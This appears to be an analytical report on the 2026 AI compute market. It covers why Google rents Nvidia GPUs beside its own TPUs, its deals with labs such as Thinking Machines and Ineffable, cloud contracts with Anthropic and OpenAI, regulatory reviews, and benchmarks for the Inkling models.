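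A lab that starts on GPUs can move to TPUs later, because a finished model's parameters are numbers that any suitable chip can use. The lab does have to replace the software that runs the model. Inference is usually easier to move first, since a mistake there doesn't ruin a training run that has already cost millions of dollars. The lab can compare the model's outputs on both chips and shift more users to TPUs as the results improve.

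Outsiders might even do some of this work for Thinking Machines. Anyone can download Inkling, so Google or the developers of SGLang or vLLM could write the code to run it on TPUs. The lab already keeps data at Google, so it could rent a few TPUs for a trial without first moving everything to another cloud. If the trial went well, the lab might serve Inkling's users from TPUs and continue training on Nvidia's chips.

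Thinking Machines may have little room for TPUs because it has announced plans for at least one gigawatt of computing capacity, all of it on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. OpenAI is large enough to order a gigawatt of TPUs and still take 12 gigawatts from Nvidia. If Thinking Machines has placed a firm order, any TPUs would be an extra expense while the lab is still raising money for its GPUs. If the order is flexible, the lab could wait to see how TorchTPU works for others before deciding how much of its next computing budget to spend with Nvidia.

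## Why Google rents out Nvidia GPUs beside its own TPUs

Google rents out Nvidia GPUs because many AI labs want them and could easily get them from another cloud. It probably earns more on a TPU, but a lab that rents GPUs also pays for storage and databases, and may add TPUs later. Thinking Machines may already have done so, since chief executive Sundar Pichai named it as a TPU customer in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), a week after the April announcement. Google was short of computing capacity at the time, but the lab's software is a better explanation for its choice of GPUs than a shortage of TPUs.

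### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London after more than a decade at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. There he led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. Fortune (2026) counts Ineffable and Thinking Machines among the "neolabs," companies founded in the past two years that want to build frontier AI. Ineffable has no product yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

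On June 16, 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Ineffable had chosen it as its "preferred," though not necessarily only, cloud partner. The lab will use one of the largest clusters of A5X, Google's machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner," a system that uses reinforcement learning to learn from its own experience instead of from human data. Such a system needs fast connections between chips because it continuously generates new attempts and learns from them. Silver called Google Cloud "the best fit for our reinforcement learning infrastructure."

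This explains why Ineffable might prefer Google to another cloud, but not why it chose GPUs. Google also sells the TPU 8i for reinforcement learning, and Silver almost certainly knew TPUs well enough to consider them, since he came from a company that trains its own models on them. He may have wanted software that he could move to another cloud, or hired engineers who knew Nvidia's tools better. Google may also not have had a large block of new TPUs to offer him.

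Google and Nvidia both invested in Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round, at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on its investment. Google therefore rented a competitor's chips to a company it partly owns. Google's investment evidently didn't require Ineffable to use TPUs, but Nvidia's may have contributed to the lab's choice of GPUs.

The cluster may be smaller than it sounds in the announcement, since few customers had any Vera Rubin machines in June. At CoreWeave's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, Ineffable's whole seed round would pay for about 140 megawatts for one year.

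### Mirendil

Mirendil is building AI systems to speed up AI research, including designing experiments and evaluating the results. In August 2026 it agreed to use both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs at Google, according to *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications* (Mowry, 2026). The lab will use them for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and for post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

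Mowry, who runs Google's work with start-ups, said the mix of chips let Mirendil get computing power "very quickly" and match each kind of work to the most suitable chip over time. Tarre (2026) adds in *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* that many AI companies want to avoid depending on one type of chip, though Mirendil did not give that as a reason for the mix.

By the time of the announcement, Mirendil was already running a cluster of TPU v5p chips, which are older than Ironwood, while its Nvidia machines were still "coming online soon." Because its software could run on TPUs, the lab could start work without waiting for the GPUs.

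Smaller labs such as Mirendil can also benefit from a second type of chip. Google reduced the work of using both by helping to design the system and providing a service that sets up TPU and GPU clusters, but the lab still has to make its own models run well on each. Neither company disclosed the size of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra work is worthwhile. Mowry does not mention any investors, so it is unclear whether Google or Nvidia owns shares in Mirendil.

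### What Google earns from each type of chip

When Google buys a GPU, the price includes Nvidia's profit. Google designs TPUs itself, with Broadcom's help, so it keeps more of the rental income. According to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*, Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian told an investor conference in September 2026 that Google's AI servers overall pay for themselves in less than two years, and that its own chips take half as long as GPUs.

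Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, took Kurian to mean that TPUs pay back their investment in half the overall average of two years, so in less than one year. But in the words Haranas quotes, Kurian compared TPUs with GPUs, not with that average.

An example shows what that would mean. Suppose Google spends $1 billion on each type of chip and gets the whole $2 billion back in exactly two years. The GPUs would then take three years to pay for themselves and the TPUs a year and a half. Kurian also said that five-year commitments make up most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts. Over five years the results would be:

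| $1 billion spent on | Income per year | Income over five years | Surplus over the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $0.33 billion | $1.67 billion | $0.67 billion |
| TPUs | $0.67 billion | $3.33 billion | $2.33 billion |

The TPUs would earn a surplus 3.5 times as large. The real gap could be quite different, because Kurian did not say which costs and income he was counting. Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI agent service for companies, runs on TPUs, so some of the chips' apparent advantage may come from selling software.

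If a lab will only rent GPUs, Google can either take the smaller surplus of $0.67 billion or get nothing. But when Google's data centers are full, a rack of GPUs takes up space and power that a rack of TPUs could use. Renting out GPUs would then make sense only if Google couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its buildings, or if it wanted the customer for other reasons.

### What else a GPU customer may buy

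One reason Google rents out Nvidia GPUs is that the labs using them also buy its other services. Thinking Machines pays Google for storage, a database and Kubernetes as well as GPUs, and it would need similar services with TPUs. Haranas reported in October that, according to Kurian, companies building AI agents with Gemini also buy computing power to run the agents, storage for the agents' memories and databases to supply context. Google made a similar pitch when it announced the Ineffable deal, contrasting its networking and storage with a mere "box of chips."

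Pichai told investors in April that Google Cloud's customers had exceeded their initial commitments by 45%. If Thinking Machines had committed $3 billion and exceeded that by the same percentage, it would spend $4.35 billion. But that figure of 45% covers all kinds of customers, and a young lab may have much less money to spare than a bank or a retailer.

A lab that already rents GPUs from Google is also easier to persuade to use TPUs than a CoreWeave customer, which would have to switch clouds as well as chips. Google therefore has a reason to accept a lower profit on GPUs at first, although no Google executive seems to have described this as a plan.

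Executives have been more open about the need for variety. Pichai called Nvidia's GPUs "a core part of our AI accelerator portfolio" and said that Google offered the industry's widest choice of computing hardware. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer* gives the reason as "one size doesn't fit all." Without GPUs, Google would lose any lab whose software runs only on them.

Google also needs Nvidia's hardware for some of its own sales. At Cloud Next in April, Nvidia announced a preview of Gemini, Google's best-known AI model, running on its Blackwell GPUs in Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can install on their own premises.

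### Did Google have TPUs to spare in April 2026?

If Google couldn't supply enough TPUs, Thinking Machines might have taken GPUs regardless of what its engineers preferred. There is good evidence that Google was short of computing capacity in general. Pichai told investors on April 29 that Google was "compute constrained in the near term" and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, called the demand from inside and outside the company "unprecedented."

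An analyst asked Pichai how he divided the available capacity. Pichai said that Google starts with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models, because everything else depends on them. It also makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud business. He gave no percentages. In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for itself.

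Google trains Gemini on TPUs and gives DeepMind priority, which probably makes TPUs scarcer than GPUs for other customers. Anthropic also expected well over a gigawatt of TPU capacity during 2026. A new customer wanting a large TPU cluster that spring would have had to compete with both DeepMind and Anthropic.

But Thinking Machines needed much less than either of them. A $3 billion contract would supply at most about an eighth of the capacity Anthropic expected that year. Google could probably have found that much TPU capacity for a customer it wanted, though perhaps not in one place or when the lab wanted it.

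Pichai was also talking about computing power in general, not TPUs in particular. GPUs were scarce too, as the jump in B200 rental prices that spring showed. Mirendil's experience in August suggests that older TPUs, at least, were sometimes easier to get than GPUs.

Google may have been short of buildings or electricity as well as chips. In the same call, Pichai announced that Google would start delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers, which would be a strange decision if only chips were in short supply. Adding GPUs would not have solved a shortage of buildings or electricity, because GPUs need both too.

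However, Google's agreement to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX suggests that it turns to GPUs when it can't provide enough capacity of its own. It may have done so for some customers in April.

A shortage may have affected the price and delivery date that Google could offer for TPUs, but it probably wasn't the deciding factor, because Thinking Machines had already built Tinker on GPUs and chosen Nvidia for its next systems. The shortage explanation would be much stronger if it turned out that the lab had asked for a large TPU cluster and Google had turned it down.

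### Thinking Machines as a TPU customer

Pichai's remark about Thinking Machines complicates all the explanations. He told investors that TPUs were ahead in "performance, cost and power efficiency for customers like Thinking Machines Lab." He also named Hudson River Trading, a financial firm, and Boston Dynamics, a robot maker.

The remark deserves some weight because it was part of Pichai's prepared speech, which a public company normally checks carefully. But the speechwriter may have confused the two types of chip, since Google had announced the lab a week earlier as a customer of AI Hypercomputer, which includes both. No other public statement by Google or Thinking Machines seems to confirm that the lab uses TPUs.

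If Pichai was right, the lab was probably using TPUs for a small part of its work, such as experiments or some inference, since it trained Inkling on GPUs. That would leave the question of why it put its most important work on GPUs.

The software explanation still holds in that case, because a lab can adapt one program to TPUs much faster than it can move its whole training system. The shortage explanation is less convincing, since Google evidently had some TPUs for the lab, though possibly too few for a frontier training run.

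### TPUs in other companies' data centers

Pichai said in April that financial firms, and in some cases frontier labs, wanted TPUs in their own data centers. These sales let Google produce more chips, which lowers the cost of each one and helps pay for the next generation. Google also doesn't have to provide the building or the electricity.

Ashkenazi expected only a small percentage of the revenue from these agreements in 2026 and the "vast majority" in 2027. But by the third quarter, Kurian was already calling sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth. Deliveries may have gone faster than planned, or the contracts may be so large that even a small percentage of their revenue adds noticeably to growth. He also said that growth was very strong without these sales, and that Google Cloud Platform, the part of the business that rents out computers, brought in most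 of the quarter's revenue.

*"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) names Anthropic as a major TPU buyer and reports that Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. The article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that direct TPU sales will reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $123 billion a year, so direct TPU sales could add about two-thirds of that amount in 2027. A forecast like this depends heavily on a few customers, and a delay at one large data center could move billions of dollars from one year to the next.

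Google's agreement with Oracle could matter more to smaller labs, which don't have their own data centers. Oracle will offer TPU systems to its customers, but probably not many before 2027 if deliveries follow the schedule Ashkenazi gave for hardware sales in general. A lab could then write its software for TPUs and still choose between at least two large clouds. Google would lose the storage and database revenue from labs that went to Oracle, but would earn money on the chips.

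This would remove one of the advantages GPUs had when Thinking Machines signed. Nvidia's customers would still have many more clouds to choose from, and a lab might reasonably worry that Google would supply its own cloud before Oracle's when TPUs ran short.

### Alphabet's results in 2026

Google Cloud has become more profitable while renting out large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Its revenue was $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating income, the profit before interest and taxes, rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating income was therefore 36% of revenue, up from 24% the year before.

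The table shows how quickly the business grew during the year. The second-quarter figures come from *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026). Free cash flow is the money Alphabet has left after paying for its operations and capital spending. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the last two free cash flow figures.

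| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Backlog | Alphabet's free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third | $30.7 billion | 103% | $567.7 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The third-quarter backlog figure covers all of Alphabet, so it may not be exactly comparable with the others. The backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter, partly because Google began to include sales of TPU hardware. Since then, revenue has grown faster than the backlog. Google would have needed almost six years to deliver its backlog at the first quarter's rate of revenue, and would need a little over four and a half at the third quarter's.

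In April, Ashkenazi expected Google to turn just over half of the $462 billion into revenue within two years. That averages about $29 billion a quarter, more than the cloud business's total quarterly revenue at the time. To deliver that much, Google has to build data centers and fill them with chips very quickly.

Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Gerut reports that Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Some of the money is for Search, YouTube and Gemini, but Google Cloud's operating income would have covered only about a fifth of the quarter's spending. In June, Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

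### The case against renting out GPUs

Google pays its main competitor in AI chips when it buys Nvidia GPUs to rent out. Nvidia can use the profits to develop better GPUs and invest in more labs, some of which will then write their software for those GPUs, making TPUs a little harder to sell. But while demand for GPUs exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell the same chips to CoreWeave or Microsoft if Google stopped renting them out, so Google would lose customers without hurting Nvidia much.

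GPUs also tie up Google's money for longer. In the example above, if a lab stopped paying after one year, Google would have recovered a third of the cost of the GPUs, compared with two-thirds for TPUs. Google could use the idle TPUs for Gemini. It could try to rent the GPUs to someone else, but probably at a lower price if a newer generation had come out.

The money matters more now that Alphabet spends more cash than it brings in. Rijo found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's October filing, nearly twice its backlog, with some stretching past 2031. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on the day it published its third-quarter results, partly because Search had grown more slowly than analysts expected. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, blamed the fall on Alphabet's "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash."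 He saw the problem as how to pay for the expansion, not a lack of demand.

Demand could still be fragile, because a few companies account for much of the backlog. Anthropic's minimum commitment and the Crux AI contract together make up about $138 billion, roughly a quarter of the backlog. Google also owns shares in both companies, so, like Nvidia, it could lose sales and investments at the same time.

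Google has a wider range of customers than that suggests. Vahdat counted nearly 100 TPU customers in November, including trading firms, retailers and universities, although Kurian had claimed more than 100 "significant" ones two weeks earlier. Sales of Gemini to businesses have also grown quickly and don't depend on any particular AI lab surviving.

GPU contracts with young labs add little to Google's risk. Even if Thinking Machines had committed almost $10 billion, its contract would be less than 2% of Alphabet's October backlog. Google could absorb the loss if the lab failed, and it could probably find another customer for the GPUs because computing power is so scarce.

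## How Amazon, Microsoft and smaller clouds tie labs to long contracts

Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each rented computing power from several clouds, but they had also promised those clouds far more money. The large clouds now keep labs mainly through minimum spending commitments, usually combined with investments, and Amazon also uses its own chip to keep them. As far as outsiders know, Google's April agreement with Thinking Machines has few of these ties.

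### Amazon's ten-year contract with Anthropic

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The agreement covers Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors and the second through fourth generations of its Trainium chips. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and offered up to $20 billion more.

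Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, Sean reports, citing the company's IPO filing. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference. Its Google contract also requires it to pay for any shortfall.

Anthropic's minimum spending probably pays for much less than five gigawatts. It averages $11 billion a year, or $2.2 billion per gigawatt if Anthropic rented all five for the whole contract. CoreWeave earned about $8 billion per gigawatt in 2025, and at that rate $11 billion would rent about 1.4 gigawatts. Trainium may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's GPUs, and the capacity will arrive gradually, but most of the "up to" five gigawatts still seems to be optional.

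Trainium is nevertheless a large part of Anthropic's computing power. In April the company was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and it expected to have nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), labs could get Trainium only through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon's programming tools for it worked only with Amazon's chips. A lab that relied on Trainium would therefore have to switch chips if it left Amazon's cloud.

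Anthropic has reduced that risk by building software that divides its work among chips from four makers. Forlini reports that this took "years of significant investment." A young lab that built everything for Trainium would find it much harder to leave Amazon.

Amazon also has a financial interest in Anthropic that Fortune (2026) valued at $74.2 billion, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. More than half of that was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. But its shares give Amazon little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners, and Amazon can't own more than 12% of the company unless the limit is waived.

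The terms of Amazon's financing may matter more than its shares in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon has promised Anthropic $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, for reaching computing milestones. That is less than the announced $20 billion, which may have included money on other terms. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which the 12% limit kept from converting into shares. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

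### Amazon's contracts with OpenAI

Amazon's first large contract with OpenAI, worth $38 billion, dates from November 2025, according to Chain Store Age. Amazon announced it as a contract for Nvidia GPUs. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies were expanding the contract by $100 billion over eight years. The expansion includes about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium3 and future Trainium4 chips.

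At the same time, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI's added spending averages $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment could cover the first four years. If all the added spending went on Trainium, OpenAI would pay about $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, five gigawatts would cost Anthropic about $31 billion a year, nearly three times its minimum.

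OpenAI depends much less on Trainium than Anthropic does. Its two gigawatts of Trainium capacity are a sixth of the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity that Jensen Huang has said it has or plans to have by 2030. OpenAI expects to use the Trainium chips partly for products that Amazon will sell. One is a "Stateful Runtime Environment," software that lets AI agents remember earlier work. Amazon will offer it through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Amazon will also be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of agents.

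These terms give Amazon a different kind of exclusivity from the one Microsoft used to have. OpenAI can rent computing power from any provider, but companies that want Frontier through a cloud provider can get it only from Amazon.

### How Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion, in 2019. OpenAI announced that July that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. The companies reaffirmed the exclusivity in 2023, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates its start to that year.

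OpenAI took a long time to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff found a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code, made 17 months after the announcement, with the note "move to azure." OpenAI was much smaller then and had far less software to move, so a large lab might need even longer today.

The companies have since ended the exclusivity in three steps:

| Date | What Microsoft gave up | What it kept or gained |
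|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider | A right of first refusal on new computing capacity |
| October 2025 | The right of first refusal | An additional $250 billion of Azure purchases and a 27% stake |
| April 2026 | The exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models | A license to the models until 2032, and an end to its revenue-share payments on OpenAI products it resells |

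Microsoft had a right of first refusal, so it could take on a new computing contract before OpenAI gave it to a competitor. OpenAI announced the end of that right together with the $250 billion commitment, so Microsoft probably accepted guaranteed spending in exchange. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* lists the 27% stake as part of the same deal. At CoreWeave's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, $250 billion would pay for about six gigawatts for five years.

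Even after October, Azure was the only cloud where OpenAI could offer products it developed with other companies through its API, the interface that lets outside programs use its models. This restriction became awkward in February, when OpenAI agreed to build software for Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft and OpenAI dropped it two months later. THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now serve all its products to customers on any cloud.

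Microsoft's exclusive right to OpenAI's technology boosted its cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news that it had lost that right, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. But OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, so Microsoft will still earn something from OpenAI's sales on other clouds.

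### Microsoft's contract with Anthropic

While Microsoft was loosening its hold on OpenAI, it signed a deal with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. On November 18, 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity, running on Nvidia hardware, and to contract for up to another gigawatt (Anthropic, 2025). *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

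By November 2026, Anthropic's filing listed a minimum spending commitment of $44.9 billion with Microsoft, running from that month to mid-2033. The extra $14.9 billion may be for part of the optional gigawatt. Microsoft would invest at most 11% of the $44.9 billion. Unlike Amazon's investment in OpenAI, that would cover less than a year of payments.

Under this contract, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, so the $44.9 billion minimum is firm only if Microsoft delivers the capacity. Zinner and Sean do not report a similar protection in Anthropic's Google and Amazon contracts. The clause may prove useful, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

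### Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX

Oracle and CoreWeave sell labs computing capacity on other companies' chips, and they borrow heavily to build it. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. That month, OpenAI said its agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts was worth more than $300 billion over five years. That is more than $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt, well above CoreWeave's average revenue per gigawatt. OpenAI may have counted more than rent, or Oracle may be recovering the cost of new data centers over a short period.

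CoreWeave signed three contracts with OpenAI in 2025, for up to $11.9 billion in March, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, a total of $22.4 billion. As part of the March contract, CoreWeave issued $350 million of its shares to OpenAI. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the cloud owns part of the lab. The shares gave OpenAI a financial interest in CoreWeave's success and gave CoreWeave a well-known shareholder just before it went public.

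CoreWeave borrows against its customers' contracts, so a lab that stopped paying would hurt it much more than it would hurt Amazon. Its interest payments are already heavy, and EconoTimes attributed its $709 million loss in the third quarter of 2026 to them. CoreWeave therefore can't easily let a struggling lab postpone its payments.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX's AI business are very large but could be short. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than the combined average minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Sean puts at roughly $34 billion. But Zinner reports that the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could be out of both contracts by about the end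 of June. SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity with the same notice, which would be a serious problem for a lab with nowhere else to run its models.

### Six kinds of ties

These contracts combine six kinds of ties: shares in the lab, minimum spending, exclusive rights (including rights of first refusal), use of the cloud's own chips, additional services such as storage, and resale of the lab's models. The table compares the contracts with the Thinking Machines agreement.

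| Cloud and lab | Shares | Spending | Exclusive rights | Cloud's own chip | Additional services | Resale of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to 12% | At least $110 billion | None known | Trainium | Graviton processors | Yes |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion planned | $138 billion | Frontier on outside clouds | Trainium, about 2 gigawatts | Software for agents | Yes |
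| Microsoft and OpenAI | 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion, added in 2025 | Ended by April 2026 | Joint work on chips planned | Not itemized | Yes |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | None known | No, Nvidia GPUs | Not itemized | Yes |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None announced | More than $300 billion | None known | No | Not itemized | Not part of the announcement |
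| CoreWeave and OpenAI | OpenAI owns CoreWeave shares | Up to $22.4 billion | None known | No | Not itemized | Not part of the announcement |
| Google and Thinking Machines | None known | Undisclosed, reportedly billions | None known | TPU use unconfirmed | Storage, database, Kubernetes | None announced |

Google's best-documented tie to Thinking Machines is the cloud services it provides alongside the GPUs. Under its contract with Amazon, Anthropic gets money, chips and cloud services from one supplier. Thinking Machines gets its GPUs and cloud services from Google but some of its money from Nvidia, so it could leave Google without losing an investor or rewriting its software for another chip.

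Reselling a lab's models also ties the lab to a cloud provider, though less obviously, because the lab earns income from it. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic might lose some of them if it took Claude off Amazon's cloud. Google can't tie Thinking Machines to its cloud much this way, because customers can run the lab's open-weight model, Inkling, on any cloud with suitable hardware.

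### What the FTC found

The FTC opened its study in January 2024 and published the staff report a year later. The study examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. The staff had access to internal documents, but the published version omits many details and often doesn't identify the company it describes.

One cloud provider had claimed publicly that its investment was separate from the lab's commitment to buy computing power, and that different teams negotiated each. The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investment and the commitment as linked. One provider's list of reasons for a partnership began with the opportunity for a large spending commitment. At the time, Anthropic had agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. Anthropic's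 minimum spending commitment is now more than three times the total Amazon has invested or announced.

The documents also help explain why clouds accept the risk of building for a single lab. One provider noted that it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

At least one lab effectively had to offer its models on its partner's cloud at the same time, and with the same quality, as through its own API. A cloud could also learn a great deal about its partner lab. At least one cloud saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so this information could help them compete with the labs that supply it.

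Young labs may have had to commit to long contracts to get a large GPU cluster at all. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed a lot of GPUs for short periods but couldn't make long commitments. Some labs waited months for chips. GPUs were scarce again when Thinking Machines signed its deal in April 2026.

FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to change clouds and could leave other labs with less computing power. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, was firmer, saying in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships* that such partnerships can create lock-in.

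### The replies and later action by regulators

When the study began, Microsoft's Rima Alaily said that partnerships like the one with OpenAI were "promoting competition and accelerating innovation," according to The Verge Today. Google hoped the study would expose companies that "don't offer the openness of Google Cloud," according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon declined to comment. Google's reply served its own interests, since its larger cloud competitors were also under investigation, but its partner Anthropic was already using Amazon's cloud as well.

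In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts in the FTC report but objected to its section on possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support conclusions about the industry's future, and advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism." He was right that the evidence was narrow. OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, one of the staff's main examples of a restriction on switching, began to end within days.

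Ferguson became the FTC's chairman that month, which gave his objections more weight. But he also wanted the agency to make sure big technology companies didn't control AI start-ups to protect themselves from competition. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated the report and the commissioners' statements together as a guide to future enforcement. By August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships.

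The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same partnerships as possible mergers. In 2024 it decided that it couldn't review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic under merger law. In March 2025 it reached the same decision about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but didn't control it. Merger law is a poor fit for these deals because a lab can owe a cloud provider $100 billion without giving it any voting rights.

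European regulators have since paid more attention to the cloud market itself. In July 2025, a British inquiry recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special competition rules. That November, the European Commission began examining whether their clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for dominant online platforms. Rules that made it cheaper to change clouds would help labs move their software and data, but probably wouldn't cancel the minimum spending commitments they have already signed.

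### Labs on several clouds

Exclusivity has weakened since the FTC's study. The November 2025 agreement made Claude the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025). OpenAI now has contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

Using several clouds protects a lab if one has an outage, delivers late or raises its prices for new capacity. The lab still owes the minimum on each contract.

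Long commitments have worked well for Anthropic so far. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and only 55% a year later. Its revenue grew much faster than the cost of the capacity it had reserved. The same contracts would hurt the company if its growth slowed.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has promised its cloud providers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. The minimum payments it owed Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as listed in October, were about 25 times as large. Anthropic has begun to close the gap by offering business customers lower prices for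 noncancelable multiyear contracts with fixed minimums.

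## What a multi-billion-dollar commitment means for a young lab

Thinking Machines has released four models of its own since it signed the April agreement, and it reportedly brings in a few hundred million dollars a year. A contract worth several billion dollars is still a big gamble for such a small company. If the terms are take-or-pay, the main danger is having too little work for the GPUs, which could easily cost the lab more than a 25% fall in rental prices would.

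### The Inkling models

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15 | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | 26 billion | 5.4 billion |

The first Inkling model came out 12 weeks after Google announced the agreement. It was probably the best open-weight model from outside China at the time, though it trailed several Chinese ones. The lab described it as "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). A smaller version with 276 billion parameters, Inkling Small, followed at the end of July.

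Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. That is far above the lab's earlier models, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The lab also compared it with four other open-weight models on six tests of coding and research, and it came second in four tests and third in two. It beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on all five tests with results for both models, and every model that beat it was Chinese. The lab chose the tests and the competitors, so an outside comparison might be less favorable.

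The lab also tested how well models write fast GPU kernels. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 out of 69 tasks in ten hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December, solved 60.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63. This skill could help the lab itself, because moving to another chip would require new kernels, among other things.

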